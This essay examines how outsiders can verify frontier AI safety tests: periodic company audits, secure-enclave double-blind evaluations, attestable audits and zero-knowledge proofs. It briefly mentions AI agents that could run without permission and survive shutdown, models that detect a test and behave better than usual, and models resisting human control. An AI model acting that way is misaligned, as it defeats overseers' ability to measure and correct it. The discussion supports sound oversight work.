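METR proposes, among other things, to assess each company periodically instead of each model at release. This makes sense for loss of control, since staff may use a dangerous model for months before the public hears of it. It also replaces a vague claim that risk is "low" with the narrower question of whether agents could run without permission and survive an attempt to shut them down. The answer still depends on METR's judgement and on the companies' honesty about what they supplied. In July 2026 METR added a proposal for what outsiders should investigate after an incident, what access they would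 need and how they should share their findings.

### A test that hides the model and the questions

Engineers have been trying to reduce how much trust these arrangements need. One tool is the secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that an outside group, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), had used one to test DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI's staff include several of the people behind the audit proposal. The test questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.

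Trask and colleagues explain how such a test works:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the questions and any code for scoring the answers. AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed.
2. One of them starts an enclave in a cloud data centre and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
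3. Both ask the enclave what software it is running. The chip replies with a hash of the software, signed with a key that comes from secret numbers the manufacturer burned into the chip. Each side includes a random number in its request, so nobody can reuse an old reply.
4. Each side compares the hash with the one it expects. If they differ, it sends nothing.
5. Both sides encrypt their material and upload it. Each can read the other's code except for parts the owner has blacked out. A program checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
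6. When both have approved the code, the enclave puts the questions to the model and sends the results to whoever they agreed should get them. It then shuts down.

In the pilot, AVERI decrypted the model's answers, and its staff graded them. Singapore's government AI safety institute then ran a second test with its own questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined makes the software that coordinated both tests.

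Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, citing figures from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and found that legal agreements and code review took far more effort than the computing. They do not give the total money or staff time required.

If everything works, the enclave proves that a specific set of questions ran on the model the developer loaded, and that neither side saw the other's secrets. The pilot fell short of that. Google couldn't easily rebuild its model from open-source parts, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the exact operating system, and Google's own service checked the chip's signature.

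AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" suggests. An enclave is supposed to be safe as long as the cloud provider and the chipmakers don't conspire against its users. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the company that must not see the questions. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. There is no sign that Google cheated, and it had little reason to cheat on a test of a small model from 2025. But a more important test would be better run in someone else's data centre.

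### Linking the result to the model people use

A test run in an enclave is evidence about the model on sale only if someone can show that it is the same model that was tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this. The enclave that runs the test signs a statement containing the score and hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and posts it in a public log. When a customer uses the model, a second enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the statement and signs each answer. The check would fail if the company had tested one version and sold another.

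Their prototype was expensive because it ran on ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) that AI companies use. Processing 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU without an enclave. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times leaves out the cost of the enclave itself. Limited memory also forced the researchers to compress the model, Llama 3.1, which then scored 51% on a general knowledge test instead of 59%. An audit of a compressed model may therefore be wrong about the full one.

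Enclaves on GPUs have since become much more practical. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts their overhead at under 7% for a small model and close to zero for a larger one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the encryption can now cover several linked GPUs, which large models need. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe a test of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs. The test also recorded what was happening inside the model, which raised the overhead to 33–38%.

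*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research group FAR.AI on a May meeting, says the largest models are still too big for this to be practical. It also says enclaves offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine.

### Proof without trusted chips

A cryptographic proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes using one to confirm a model's test scores. A zkSNARK is a short proof that a computer did a calculation correctly, and it reveals nothing about the secret numbers in the calculation, which for AI models are the weights.

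In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that can prove a specific large model generated an answer. The company first publishes a fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For each answer, it then produces a proof that the model with that fingerprint generated it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help check whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

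The developers tried FlashProve on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving an answer took about 72 times as much GPU time as producing it, and 94 times under the heaviest load. That is far too much computation for every customer's question, but a safety test is much smaller. At the reported speeds, one GPU could prove the answers to 300 short questions in about 50 minutes, and an auditor could check the proofs in about an hour and a half.

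Length is a bigger obstacle than cost. Razzaq (2026) notes in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that FlashProve can handle only 1,024 tokens per request. That is around 750 words, enough for a question and a short answer but not for the long transcript of an AI agent at work. Users also have to trust the software, because its developers don't promise that their paper, their formal proof and the program all match.

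### What no technical proof can show

An enclave's proof that a model passed a test would be just as strong if the test were bad. The proof wouldn't show whether the questions measured anything important, whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out dangerous abilities, or whether the model detected the test and behaved better than usual. It also wouldn't show how many other tests the company ran outside the enclave.

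Hiding the questions can make a bad test harder to detect. Engineers often find a broken task by reading the question and the model's answer together, which the developer can't do in a double-blind test. The evaluator would need another expert to review the questions. Trask and colleagues also don't publish Gemini's score or the number of questions.

Tests of agents may be especially hard to run in an enclave. An enclave protects secrets by restricting what can get out, but an agent may need internet access, other software and many hours to run.

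### Matching the reasons to the remedies

| Reason for secrecy | Records it covers best | What the company could still publish | How someone could check the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and attacks | Transcripts, tasks and scoring rules | Numbers of runs and failures, and the version tested | Vetted auditors, a regulator or an enclave |
| Competitors | Training methods and computing figures | Conclusions and ranges now, details later | A secure room |
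| Leaked questions | Questions and answers | Scores, methods and retired questions | Hashes and double-blind tests |
| Security | Weights and unfixed weaknesses | Whether weaknesses existed and whether it fixed them | A secure room or an enclave |
| Liability | Staff warnings and incident analyses | The basic facts of an incident | A regulator, or a court |
| Staff candour | Emails, drafts and meeting notes | Scores, and thresholds set in advance | Confidential interviews by auditors |

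### Cost, capture and delay

Some of this checking is expensive, but registering a plan and reporting the number of runs cost very little, because the company already has both. Even METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took only a small team, which a frontier developer could easily afford. The shortage of skilled auditors is a bigger constraint than money, so it would make sense to reserve the deepest audits for the few companies with the most capable models. The cheaper measures may be enough for smaller developers.

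Auditors may also become too friendly with the companies they audit, especially if the companies pay them or can end their access. Cooling-off periods and a supervisory body would help, although financial auditors have both in some countries and still miss frauds. Having several auditors with different funders is probably a better protection, since one can contradict another. Registered plans and technical proofs also make it harder for a friendly auditor to be lenient, because anyone can compare the plan with the result.

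Delay is the hardest objection to answer. Reviews such as METR's can take months, and no company will voluntarily hold back a model that long. But some checks are fast. In the UK AISI's early enclave trial with Anthropic, the test itself took less than two hours, though it used GPT-2, a small and very old model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors periodically study in depth what changes slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and run quick checks on what changes with each release.

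Some questions still can't be answered quickly, such as whether a new model would resist human control. In those cases, the company could release the model with a note listing the unfinished checks, or a regulator could require the company to wait. The choice depends on how bad the worst result might be, and a company that profits from an early release shouldn't make it alone.
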